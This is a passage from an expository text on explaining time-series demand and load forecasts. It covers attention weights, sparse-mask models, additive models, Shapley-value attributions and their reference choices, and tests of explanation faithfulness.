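The Temporal Fusion Transformer uses variable-selection networks to weight its inputs, such as price or weekday. The model turns each input into a list of numbers, and a small network gives each input a weight between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each list by its weight and adds up the results, so an input with a weight near zero has little influence on the later layers. There are separate sets of weights for fixed facts such as the store, for past inputs and for inputs known in advance. The weights in each set add up to 1, and those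 in the last two sets can change from day to day.

On data from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, past sales had the largest weight among the past inputs, at 0.32. Among the inputs known in advance, national holidays had a typical weight of 0.22 and promotions 0.17.

The second display comes from the model's attention weights on past dates. Transformers usually run several attention calculations, or heads, side by side. Each head transforms the data in its own way before mixing them, so the heads' weights refer to different things and their average means little. Lim and colleagues made all the heads share one transformation, called the values, so that they could average the heads' weights into a single table for the past dates. For electricity use, the table had clear peaks one day apart. For the grocery data, it had a weaker weekly pattern, and the last few days received the most weight.

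These displays may help a developer check that the model has found the weekly cycle, but they do much less for a planner who has one forecast to accept or change. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, point out that the TFT's weights do not show how an input influences the forecast and do not add up to it. A promotion weight of 0.17 has no sign, so the promotion may have raised the forecast or lowered it. The weight also has no units, and it does not mean that the promotion accounts for 17 per cent of the bottles. It multiplies a vector that may be large or small, and the result passes through several more layers. Because the weights in each set must add up to 1, the weekday's weight can fall just because the promotion's rose. The model also provides no way to compare the weights on past inputs with those on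 future ones.

The grocery results suggest another limit, because the promotion weight lay between 0.155 and 0.182 in eight out of ten cases. A weight that varies so little describes the model's general behavior and is unlikely to explain why this Saturday's forecast is 30 bottles higher than last Saturday's.

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with language models. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights often disagreed with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that year that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, whereas a real model has to produce its weights by itself. They also argued that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation,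 since a plausible account need not be the only possible one. The TFT's shared values make its attention heads comparable, but they do not settle this question. An attention table is better treated as a suggestion about which dates to check than as a statement of what the forecast depended on.

### Forecasting from a few pieces of history

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a newer design, IB-Forecast, which first removes what is ordinary about the recent past and then forecasts from selected pieces of what remains. The forecasting step has no access to the rest of the history, so the display has to match what the model used.

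The model starts with a window of history, such as the last 96 hours of electricity load. It subtracts the window's average and divides by its standard deviation, which removes the level and the scale. It then subtracts a learned seasonal profile, a table of typical values for each hour of the day. The remainder is each hour's departure from normal.

Next, the model cuts the remainder into 12-hour patches, and a small network opens or closes a gate for each one. The list of open and closed gates is the binary mask. The forecasting step receives the open patches and a row of zeros in place of each closed one. Finally, the model adds the profile back and restores the scale and level.

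For example, suppose a region's load averaged 1,000 megawatts over the window, with a standard deviation of 100, and its profile for 6 p.m. is +1.5. The normal load at that hour is then 1,150 megawatts. If yesterday's was 1,200, the departure is +0.5. An open gate passes on the +0.5, while a closed one passes on zero, which assumes a normal evening. If the model then predicts a departure of +0.2 for tomorrow at 6 p.m., the forecast is 1,000 + 100 × (1.5 + 0.2) = 1,170 megawatts. The model subtracts the profile before the gate because a zero in the original data would mean a blackout rather than a normal load.

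Training penalises the model for both forecast error and opening gates. The user can set a budget, such as 20 per cent of the patches. In one of the paper's examples, the model opened the gates for 16 per cent, so the values in the other patches never reached the forecasting step.

That guarantee is limited because the average and standard deviation come from the whole window, so a heatwave in a closed patch can still raise the forecast by raising the average. The network that sets the gates also uses every patch to determine which to open. The mask gives no amounts, so an operator can see that the forecast used Tuesday afternoon, but not whether that patch added or subtracted 50 megawatts.

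### Does readability cost accuracy?

Forecasters long saw little conflict between simple models and accurate ones. Feddersen and Cleophas note that researchers regarded classical statistical methods, which are fairly easy to follow, as more accurate than machine learning. The M5 competition changed this view for data with many covariates. According to Iyer and Dabbeeru, its winner averaged two kinds of LightGBM model, one that forecast each future day directly and one that used its own earlier forecasts as inputs. No planner could read such a combination, and its success made it seem that accuracy required giving up readability.

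The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects that conclusion. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, complex and simple models often perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data carefully. She added that when many models are nearly equally accurate, at least one is likely to be readable. She also objected to post-hoc explanations of black-box models. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the same as the model, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere.

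She claims that a good readable model usually exists if someone looks for it. One simple model's failure therefore does not refute the claim, and a readable model's success supports it only for similar data. Demand forecasting should be a favourable case because price, promotion, weekday and weather are meaningful quantities.

The HNAM experiments are the closest test in retail. Feddersen and Cleophas forecast daily sales up to two weeks ahead with data from Walmart, Favorita and a medium-sized retailer. They compared HNAM with the TFT, Prophet and two classical methods, SARIMAX and exponential smoothing (ETS). SARIMAX extends past patterns and can use covariates, while ETS uses only past sales and gives recent ones more weight. The table shows the MAE divided by each series' standard deviation, so lower is better.

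| Model | Walmart | Favorita | Medium-sized retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNAM | 0.571 | 0.430 | 0.428 |
| TFT | 0.601 | 0.413 | 0.427 |
| ETS | 0.748 | 0.591 | 0.647 |
| SARIMAX | 0.796 | 0.637 | 0.715 |
| Prophet | 0.838 | 0.643 | 0.674 |

HNAM was more accurate than the TFT on the Walmart data, less accurate on Favorita and equally accurate on the third dataset. Its training time ranged from less than half to just over half of the TFT's. Prophet is also additive, but its error was about 50% higher than HNAM's, so the accuracy of an additive model depends on how it is built. Unlike Prophet, HNAM learns from all the series together and allows its components to interact. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters more.

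However, the comparison did not use the strongest available competitors. It included no boosted trees, and the researchers did not tune either neural network. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025), which tested the TFT and N-BEATS among others, rates tree-based models a strong fit for physical shops and neural networks a weak to moderate one. So HNAM has matched a capable black-box model, but not yet the kind that retailers would most likely use.

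Iyer and Dabbeeru tested a partly readable world model, with a baseline and a lift, against tuned LightGBM trees. The two were close in accuracy on products used to train both. On products kept out of training, the world model's forecasts were within 11 per cent of actual sales, while LightGBM's were too low. But LightGBM was clearly more accurate on heavily promoted products in six of nine data sets. It was also more accurate in price-cut weeks in all six categories they studied from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain.

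This matters because planners are most likely to want a promotion effect for those products. The researchers deliberately included four categories in which an earlier version of the world model did worst, so the result may exaggerate the gap. The comparison is also between two whole designs, so it does not show that separating baseline from lift caused the loss of accuracy.

Hertel and colleagues forecast the hourly electricity load of TransnetBW, a German transmission operator, for the week ahead, using the previous week's load, the calendar and the weather. Their own model, SHAPformer, is a transformer trained on random subsets of its inputs, which makes its Shapley values quick to compute.

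| Model | What a user can read | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week | Everything | 652.3 |
| Linear regression | One fixed coefficient per input | 553.7 |
| TFT | Weights on inputs and past hours | 390.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Nothing directly | 387.0 |
| SHAPformer | Shapley values | 265.9 |
| Standard transformer | Nothing directly | 263.1 |

Here the plainest model, linear regression, had more than twice the transformer's error. But a linear regression without interactions is a weak representative of readable models, because it cannot let a holiday's effect on load differ between noon and night. The study includes no modern additive model such as HNAM, so it does not show how much of the gap a better readable model would close. The errors would also be larger in a control room, because the study used reconstructed past weather, which in effect gave every model a perfect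 weather forecast.

Part of the TFT's error came from the days before Christmas. Its attention does not let a forecast for one day use information about later days, so it could not account for the coming holidays. The rest came from greater variation between training runs, so the poor result had little to do with the model's weights. SHAPformer came within about 1 per cent of the standard transformer, but its explanations required longer training. In the TFT's own paper, the variable-selection networks, which help make the model readable, also improved its accuracy. When Lim and colleagues replaced them with fixed weights, the error on the high-end forecasts rose by about 4 per cent on average.

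Zheng and colleagues make the strongest claim that a readable model need not lose accuracy. They averaged the mean squared error (MSE), the square of the RMSE, over five public data sets, four on electricity transformers and one on weather. The readable model IB-Forecast scored 0.344, against 0.343 for the best black box, TQNet, and 0.420 for the TFT. Two other readable models, PatchDecomp and DLinear, scored 0.358 and 0.407. PatchDecomp adds up a contribution from each patch of history, and DLinear is a simple linear model.

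Three details weaken this claim. The researchers ran and tuned their own model but copied the black-box scores from TQNet's paper. They removed the TFT's ability to use inputs known in advance, since the data sets have none, so its score is weak evidence of how it would do with a promotion calendar. They also used the 20 per cent budget for their studies of explanations and a looser setting elsewhere, so the headline score does not seem to come from the sparse masks that would be easiest to read.

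With those masks, the model used 13 to 20 per cent of the history, and its MSE was up to 3.5 per cent higher than that of a version that could use all of it. On a road-traffic data set with 862 series, IB-Forecast was 9 per cent worse than TQNet. A loss of a few per cent may still be acceptable. But on some of these data sets, part of the accuracy comes from a learned daily profile, which any model could include. Removing it raised the error on one of them by 10 per cent, more than the sparse masks did.

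The evidence partly supports Rudin. Flexible readable models can come close to good neural networks, so poor results from Prophet or linear regression are not a reason to give up on readability. But the evidence does not yet show that a readable model can match well-tuned boosted trees on promoted products.

### Readable for one product or for thousands

Researchers usually demonstrate readability with a chart of one series, but planners seldom work with one series at a time. The British retailer in the previous section had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. If they did nothing else in a 40-hour week, they could give each forecast about 22 seconds. HNAM's two-week forecast for one product in one store has 14 daily levels and, with four covariates, up to 56 effects. Most of the effects are zero on an ordinary day, but nobody could read the rest for the whole product range.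 Showing several models, as Zhang and colleagues propose, would multiply the work.

The TFT's weights, by contrast, can be summarised for the whole chain in one table. A manager can read it in a minute, but it gives almost no information about a particular product on a particular day.

Effects stated in units can be added across products as well as across the parts of a forecast. A category manager can sum the promotion effects of 200 drinks and compare the total with the extra sales that the promotion budget assumes. Software can also search the parts, for example by listing only the products whose promotion effect is far from what their last three promotions added. A weight of 0.17 can't be used in either way. For a planner with thousands of products, a model is readable if a program can sort its parts, add them up and check them against past results. The planner then needs charts only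 for the few forecasts that stand out.

The public data sets provide little evidence of how well this would work, because they lack much of what planners ask about. IB-Forecast's data sets include no promotions. The M5 data include prices but no record of planned promotions, while the Favorita data mark promotions but not prices. Feddersen and Cleophas also tested only products with steady, high sales, which left 221 of M5's 30,490 Walmart series, partly because none of their data sets recorded whether a product was out of stock.

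Stock-outs can distort a readable model without any visible sign. If the water shelf is empty by noon on every promoted Saturday, recorded sales can't exceed what the shelf held. The model may then learn that a promotion adds 20 bottles when customers would have bought an extra 50. The screen would show "promotion +20", the parts would add up to the forecast, and the figure would pass tests against recorded sales, so only someone who remembered the empty shelf would have reason to question it.

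## Dividing a forecast among its inputs with Shapley values

A company that keeps a black-box model can add an attribution, which divides one forecast among its inputs and gives each a signed number of bottles, megawatts or patients. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In a forecast, the inputs are the players and the forecast is the winnings. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought the Shapley value and several related methods for explaining machine-learning models together under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

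### Averaging over every order

Suppose the water store's manager wants to know why the formula forecasts 160 bottles for a hot Saturday with a promotion, but forecast 80 for a quiet Saturday with no heat or promotion. The store had sold 100 bottles the week before the hot Saturday and 75 the week before the quiet one. To divide the extra 80 bottles among the inputs, the manager could start from the quiet Saturday, switch one input at a time to its value on the hot Saturday, and note how much the forecast rises at each step.

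The result depends on the order, because whichever of promotion and heat comes later gets credit for the 20 extra bottles that come from combining them. Shapley's rule averages each input's credit over every possible order.

| Order of switching | Past sales | Promotion | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales, promotion, heat | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Past sales, heat, promotion | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Promotion, past sales, heat | 20 | 30 | 30 |
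| Promotion, heat, past sales | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Heat, past sales, promotion | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Heat, promotion, past sales | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **20** | **40** | **20** |

Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million orders, so programs use an equivalent formula that runs through sets of inputs instead:

value of input i = sum, over every set S without i, of w(S) × (f(S and i) − f(S))

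w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set S, and f(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The promotion adds 30 bottles to the quiet Saturday's forecast (weight 1/3) and 30 after past sales have switched (weight 1/6). It adds 50 after heat has switched (weight 1/6) and 50 after both have (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is 10 + 5 + 8.3 + 16.7 = 40. Ten inputs have only 1,024 sets, but each further input doubles the number.

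Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies all four of the following axioms. The numbers add up to the whole difference, here 80 bottles (efficiency). Two inputs that have the same effect in every combination get the same number (symmetry). An input that never changes the forecast gets zero (the dummy axiom). If a model is the sum of two others, each input's number is the sum of its numbers in those two (additivity). Because of additivity, planners who order by the week can add up the daily attributions to get the attribution for the week's total. But the axioms don't determine which Saturday to compare with.

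### The choice of reference

The quiet Saturday is the reference input, the ordinary input against which an attribution compares the actual one. The manager could instead compare with the last promoted Saturday, which was cool. The store had sold 100 bottles the week before, so the formula forecast 130. Only the weather differs between the two Saturdays, so heat gets credit for all 30 extra bottles. The promotion gets none because both Saturdays had one, even though removing it would still lower the forecast by 50 bottles.

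The manager has asked "why 160 and not 80?" and then "why 160 and not 130?", and both answers are correct. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the reference deliberately. They draw on psychological research showing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that a reference can also match the actual case on the factors nobody can change. For the store, that could be an equally hot Saturday without a promotion.

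| Reference, and bottles sold the week before | Its forecast | Past sales | Promotion | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, no promotion, 75 | 80 | +20 | +40 | +20 |
| Cool, promotion, 100 | 130 | 0 | 0 | +30 |
| Hot, no promotion, 100 | 110 | 0 | +50 | 0 |
| Equal mix of all four kinds of Saturday, 100 | 125 | 0 | +22.5 | +12.5 |

The last row is closest to what planners usually get, because SHAP programs commonly use a sample of past inputs as the reference. Merrick and Taly prove that filling in absent inputs from such a sample gives the average of the attributions against each reference in it. The promotion gets 40 against the cool Saturday without a promotion, 50 against the hot one, and nothing against the two that had a promotion. The average is 22.5, which is less than the promotion adds in any weather. The reference forecast of 125 is also odd, since the formula doesn't give 125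 for any of the four Saturdays. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the general objection that the average forecast may be one that nobody who understands the situation would expect.

Averaging can also hide an important input. Merrick and Taly trained a LightGBM model to forecast hourly bike rentals and explained one forecast of 210 rentals. When they compared it with the past data as a whole, the Shapley value was only 3 rentals for the hour of the day and 47 for the temperature. But in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with individual past records, the hour had the largest effect of any input. It raised the forecast in some comparisons and lowered it in others, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

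The sample size also matters. With 100 random references, the hour's Shapley value was −10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test data, the interval was 0 to 5. The standard KernelSHAP program, which works with any model, gave a warning when users supplied more than 100 references, so a user who heeded it could easily have got the sign wrong.

A single reference avoids both problems if there is a sensible one. Google's guidance, which *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites, recommends a single reference only when it is informative. Planners often have one in mind, like the last comparable promotion. A new product has no such history, so any reference for it will be somewhat arbitrary.

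### What an absent input means

To compute f(S), a program needs a forecast made without some of the inputs, but most models can't run with inputs missing. The program has to fill in values for the missing inputs, which is difficult when inputs move together.

Suppose the store runs a promotion every other Saturday and puts up a poster whenever it does. Both are inputs to the model, but the poster has no effect on its forecast. On a cool Saturday the model forecasts 130 bottles with a promotion and 100 without one, so its average is 115. One way to fill in an input that has been left out is to draw its value at random from past Saturdays, regardless of the other inputs. The promotion then gets credit for all 15 bottles by which the forecast of 130 exceeds the average, and the poster gets none.

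The alternative is to draw only from past Saturdays that agree with the inputs already known. Every past Saturday with the poster up also had a promotion, so the forecast is already 130 once the poster is known to be up. The poster and the promotion then get 7.5 bottles each. Merrick and Taly found the same effect in an invented hiring model that used only an applicant's sex. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations gave half the credit to lifting ability, which the model never used.

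The 7.5 bottles attributed to the poster could mislead a planner who is checking for double counting. The planner might conclude that the forecast already allows for posters, but the forecast would not change if the store put one up without a promotion. Random draws avoid this mistake but create combinations that never occur, such as a poster without a promotion. Sarpong and Commey write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should state those assumptions.

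### A shortcut for trees

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced the algorithm now known as TreeSHAP, which makes exact Shapley values manageable to compute for boosted trees because it doesn't try every set of inputs separately. A tree's output depends only on the tests along the path to one leaf, and each path tests only a few inputs. The algorithm therefore sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks what proportion reaches each leaf. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results from all the trees.

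The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. A model with 500 trees, 64 leaves per tree and a depth of 8 needs about 2 million steps. The emergency-department model from the first section has 183 inputs, so the number of possible sets of inputs has 56 digits.

The values are exact only for a given way of treating absent inputs. Merrick and Taly class the original TreeSHAP with the methods that account for correlations, so it may credit the poster. A later version compares the forecast with references that the user supplies. Two planners looking at the same model's forecast for the same Saturday can therefore see different "exact" values, and the chart may not show which version produced them.

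### Why demand histories are harder

Neural networks have no such shortcut, and forecasting networks take many inputs. In the SHAPformer study by Hertel and colleagues, the model uses 168 hourly values each of load and six covariates from the past week, plus 168 values of each covariate for the week ahead, or 2,184 inputs in all. The Permutation Explainer, a common program, samples some of the orders in which inputs can be added instead of trying every set of inputs. With ten orders, each run forwards and backwards, and 100 random replacements for the missing inputs at each step, one explanation takes about 4.4 million model calls. On the German load data, one explanation took eight minutes.

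Many of those calls give the model weeks that could not occur. If the program fills each calendar input separately, Monday midnight can come right before Friday noon, and a winter week can include an hour at 30°C. The training data contained no such weeks, so the model's forecasts for them may be arbitrary, but those forecasts still count towards the average.

A fixed reference avoids random fillings but is hard to choose. If each input is filled with its mean, the Shapley values explain only departures from the mean. If the reference is an ordinary working day, the holiday input gets a value of zero on every working day. The day of the week has no sensible neutral value.

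Neighbouring hours also carry nearly the same information. If the model can use Monday's or Tuesday's sales in place of the other, removing either one barely changes the forecast, so a test that removes one input at a time makes both look unimportant. Shapley values include the cases where both are missing, so they share the credit between the two days. But when a day's credit is split among its 24 hours, each hour's share may be too small to notice.

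Each future step also has its own attribution. Heat may raise the afternoon forecast without affecting the midnight one. A complete attribution for the week of load would contain 2,184 numbers for each of 168 hours, or 366,912 in total.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) gives a value to each input at each past hour, for each future hour. It estimates the values by sampling because there are too many possible sets to evaluate. One of its data sets has 14 inputs over 24 hours, which makes 2 to the power 336 sets. The values divide the forecast's error instead of the forecast, so a positive value means that the input brought the forecast closer to what happened. That could help a team find out why last month's forecasts missed, but it can't help a planner with Saturday's order, because nobody knows the error until Saturday is over.

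### Grouping the history

The usual way to reduce computing time is to treat several inputs as one. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) merges neighbouring time steps into windows. With 120 hourly steps, windows of 10 hours cut the computing time by 80 per cent compared with KernelSHAP. The reader also has 12 windows to interpret instead of 120 hours.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) groups only the older part of the history. It splits the sequence into an older and a newer part and computes the Shapley value of each, which takes only four sets. It moves the split back in time until the older part's value falls below a threshold, then treats that part as a single input. Bento and colleagues built it to explain a bank-fraud model, where the last few events matter most. For the accounts the model flagged, it could shorten the sequences to about a tenth of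 their length.

In demand forecasting, the same week last year may matter more than last month. A method that splits the history in two and treats the older part as one input would keep moving the split back until that week was in the newer part, leaving every week since then as a separate input. Positive and negative effects within the older part can also cancel, so the method might lump together weeks that matter individually. Retailers and grid operators would do better to group the history by calendar period, such as yesterday, the rest of the week and the same week last year.

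Grouping inputs also allows more realistic replacements for missing values. Hertel and colleagues divided the load history into seven days and gave each covariate a separate group. They replaced a missing day with 24 consecutive hours of real load, although these hours can still be inconsistent with the days around them. To replace the weekdays, they shifted the whole calendar by the same number of days, which keeps the days in order. With these 13 groups, an explanation took 26,000 model calls and less than four seconds.

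The choice of groups affects the results, even for inputs outside them. Suppose the water model receives the promotion as two inputs, a yes-or-no flag and a discount, and the promotion adds bottles only when both are present. Shapley values now split the 20 extra bottles for promotion and heat together among three inputs instead of two. Heat gets 10 + 6.7 = 16.7 bottles instead of 20, although the forecast is the same. Owen values, a variant of Shapley values, prevent this by first dividing the forecast among groups and then dividing each group's share among its members. The promotion gets 40 again, 20 for each of its inputs, and heat gets 20. SHAPformer uses Owen values so that splitting the past load into seven days does not change the weather's credit.

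### Withholding inputs instead of filling them in

SHAPformer can forecast without the missing inputs, so it doesn't need to fill the gaps. It removes an input completely by setting its attention weight to zero. Hertel and colleagues hid each day and each covariate at random half of the time during training, so the network learned to forecast from whatever was left. Without this step, its forecasts with missing inputs could be arbitrary. SHAPformer runs through all 8,192 combinations of its 13 input groups in 0.6 seconds.

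Withholding an input, instead of setting it to a reference value, also changes what its Shapley value means. On an ordinary day, "no holiday" gets a value of zero if the reference is the same, but it can get a nonzero value if the alternative is not knowing whether there is a holiday. In one December forecast, the holiday input raised the predicted load on working days. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the model predicts low load in December when the input is withheld, and raises its prediction when the input shows that the week has no holidays.

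They also argue that their training makes the explanations match both the model and the data, since a network that has learned to predict from any of several related inputs should divide the credit among them. An ordinary transformer with almost the same accuracy seemed to depend much more on the hour and the weekday, and much less on past load. The two networks differed in both training and explanation method, so the comparison does not show which of the two caused the different results.

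Time-series foundation models can handle histories of any length and different numbers of covariates, so they need no special training to forecast with some inputs withheld. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, tested this with Chronos-2 on load in the same part of Germany. They split the history into four blocks: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older. The three covariates were temperature, sunshine and a flag for Sundays and public holidays. They withheld the oldest block by shortening the history, later blocks by marking their values as missing, and covariates by leaving them out.

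Seven groups of inputs form 128 (2^7) possible sets. A forecast takes about 0.07 seconds and a complete explanation about 5 seconds, which is less than 128 times as long because the model has less to process when inputs are missing. With TabPFN-TS, a slower foundation model, an explanation takes about six minutes. Six minutes is acceptable for one region's daily forecast, but explaining the 26,000 weekly forecasts of the British retailer in the second section would take 36 hours even at 5 seconds each.

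This method still needs a starting point, which is the forecast when every input is withheld. The researchers used the average load of the previous 48 weeks. The Shapley formula subtracts one seventh of this figure from each of the seven groups' values, so raising it alone by 700 megawatts would lower every group's value by 100 megawatts. The operator's screen should therefore show the starting point.

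Over the year, past load received 89 per cent of the total credit, ignoring signs. The holiday flag received 4.5 per cent, temperature 3.6 and sunshine 2.7. Adding the covariates nevertheless reduced the mean absolute error by 27 per cent, from 214 to 156 megawatts. Their share of the credit is small because credit measures how far an input moves the forecast from the starting point. Past load supplies the large daily rise and fall, while the covariates make smaller corrections that matter a great deal on a few days.

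The explanations of individual days are more useful to an operator. January 6 is a public holiday in that part of Germany, and in the test year January 7 was the first working day after the long Christmas break. The holiday input correctly raised the forecast for January 7, but the previous day's low load reduced it, leaving it too low. An operator who saw that the previous day's load had reduced the forecast, and knew that the factories had reopened, would have a specific reason to raise it.

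### Explaining an imitation

Some forecasts come from several different models at once, and no single shortcut works for all of them. AWS Supply Chain, part of Amazon's cloud business, had this problem with AutoGluon, which combines classical methods, neural networks and foundation models. Zhao and Ma (2025), in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, first tried scrambling one input at a time to see how the forecasts changed, but the results were unstable. They then trained a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complex one, using LightGBM to predict AutoGluon's forecasts instead of actual sales, and explained the surrogate with TreeSHAP.

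The surrogate's inputs differ from the ensemble's. Zhao and Ma gave the surrogate only a few past values, to avoid splitting the credit among too many inputs, and added calendar fields, recent averages, trend and season. An explanation may therefore attribute 30 units to "trend" even though no part of the ensemble computed a trend in that form. The explanation is useful only if the surrogate's forecasts closely match the ensemble's, and they differed noticeably for erratic series.

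Differences in scale cause another problem. Zhao and Ma give the example of three items that sell on average 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week. If they share one reference, its forecast is the average of the three, about 436. If the forecast for the smallest item is 15 units, its Shapley values must then add up to 15 − 436 = −421. A promotion that adds 3 units to that forecast is hard to notice beside values in the hundreds. For the largest item, the same reference makes nearly every input look like a strong driver of demand.

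To solve this, they normalise each item's forecast by subtracting the item's historical average and dividing by its standard deviation. The smallest item has an average of 11.66 and a standard deviation of 2.84, so a forecast of 14.5 becomes +1. The surrogate learns to predict these scores, and its attributions explain why the forecast is one standard deviation above the item's average. Multiplying an attribution by 2.84 converts it back into units, so if the promotion's attribution is 0.8, it accounts for about 2.3 units.

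Normalisation also changes the question from why this item sells much less than others to why it will sell more than usual. The planner who orders the item needs the second answer, while a category manager deciding which products to stock may want the first.

The surrogate's forecast rarely equals the ensemble's exactly, so the displayed numbers, added to the reference forecast, may not equal the forecast the planner sees. Zhao and Ma offer an optional fix, which multiplies every number by the same factor. Suppose the reference forecast is 80 bottles, the surrogate forecasts 150 and the ensemble 160. The numbers add up to 70 but should add up to 80, so each is multiplied by 8/7. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that this step has no theoretical support. It also reverses every sign when the reference lies between the two forecasts. If the reference is still 80 but the surrogate forecasts 75 and the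 ensemble 85, the factor is −1, and an input that raised the surrogate's forecast would appear on the planner's screen as lowering it. Showing the 10-bottle gap as a separate "unexplained" item would be more honest.

Zhao and Ma tested the surrogate by adding a price effect of known size to the data, and the attributions tracked it closely. They used 70 series of daily sales by store and department. By their measure, 94 per cent of these series were more predictable than random noise, compared with only 16 per cent of the series for individual products. Planners mostly order individual products, and the surrogate would have more trouble matching the ensemble on those.

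### One holiday, seven encodings

Attributions can also help developers find out why a model uses an input badly. A team that deploys a foundation model without further training can still choose how to encode its inputs, for instance how to turn "Monday, 9 a.m., public holiday" into numbers. Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues compared seven such encodings in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (October 2026). They tested each with four foundation models on nine data sets of hourly electricity load, water use, road traffic and passenger or bike-rental numbers, forecasting one day ahead.

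Three of the encodings contain only calendar information. One numbers the hours and weekdays, another gives each hour and weekday its own yes-or-no column, and the third places them on a circle so that 11 p.m. is close to midnight. All three add a holiday flag. The other four replace the calendar with a profile of typical demand, such as the average demand at 9 a.m. on past Mondays for a Monday at 9 a.m. The model could have derived everything in these profiles from the history and the calendar.

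The table gives the MASE on holidays for some of the encodings, where the benchmark is repeating last week's values in the model's history.

| Model | No calendar | Circle and holiday flag | One profile, holidays as Sundays | Separate weekday and holiday profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.23 | 1.63 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.82 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| TiRex-2 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 1.23 | 2.10 |
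| TimesFM-3 | 2.12 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Almost every encoding helped on holidays, but by very different amounts. In TiRex-2, the worst encoding had an error 83 per cent higher than the best. On other days the differences were below 10 per cent, and some encodings made forecasts worse. TimesFM-3 scored 0.60 without a calendar and 0.63 with separate weekday and holiday profiles.

To find out why, Kreusel and colleagues computed Shapley values for two of the profile encodings by withholding blocks of history and covariates, as in the Chronos-2 study. The calendar received 20 to 34 per cent of the credit on holidays and at most 14 per cent on other days, which fits the larger gains on holidays. On ordinary days, TimesFM-3 gave the profiles more weight than Chronos-2 did and forecast worse with them than without them. The researchers conclude that TimesFM-3 had already extracted the weekly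 pattern from the history and that the profiles diluted this information.

A holiday in the Madrid traffic data shows a clearer fault. The models were given separate weekday and holiday profiles. In three of them, the holiday profile outweighed the weekday profile and lowered the forecast. In TiRex-2, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and the forecast was much too high. TiRex-2's holiday error on that data set was 2.18 with separate profiles and 1.18 with a single profile that treated holidays as Sundays. A developer who saw the cancelling effects would know to try a single profile.

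The shares of credit need careful interpretation, though, because the researchers computed the profiles once from the full history and kept them unchanged when they withheld parts of it. A model without access to last month's demand could therefore still use last month's average from the profile. Some of the credit given to the calendar belongs to past demand. The three encodings without profiles might give a different split, but the study does not include their attributions.

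The study also used attributions together with the actual outcome, which planners do not have when they place an order. The cancelling effects in TiRex-2 stand out as a fault because the other three models behaved differently and the forecast turned out too high. On the morning of the holiday, an operator with only TiRex-2 would have seen two profiles with opposite effects, and a correct forecast might show the same pattern.

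## What it means for an explanation to be faithful, and how that is measured

The water store's promotion accounted for 40, 50, 22.5 or no bottles of the forecast, depending on the reference. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. A planner cannot judge this from a chart, so researchers have devised tests for it. These tests can give conflicting results, even for a formula as simple as the water store's.

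Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the disagreement among criteria to the explanations themselves. People can check an explanation only if they know what it means, and a chart with "promotion +40, heat +20, past sales +20" could mean more than one thing. The chart is wrong if it means that cancelling the promotion would lower the forecast by 40 bottles, because the forecast would fall by 50, but it is right if it means that the promotion matters most.

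### Properties that look like faithfulness

The chart in the first section that credited heat with 40 bottles was plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a model picks up hot spells from recent sales and ignores its temperature input. A faithful chart would show zero for heat during a heatwave, and planners would probably think it was broken.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people should not judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a display for a language model that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this display, although the highlights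 have nothing to do with the model's computation. A forecasting screen could improve decisions in the same way by listing "price, promotion" beside reliable forecasts and "store code" beside doubtful ones.

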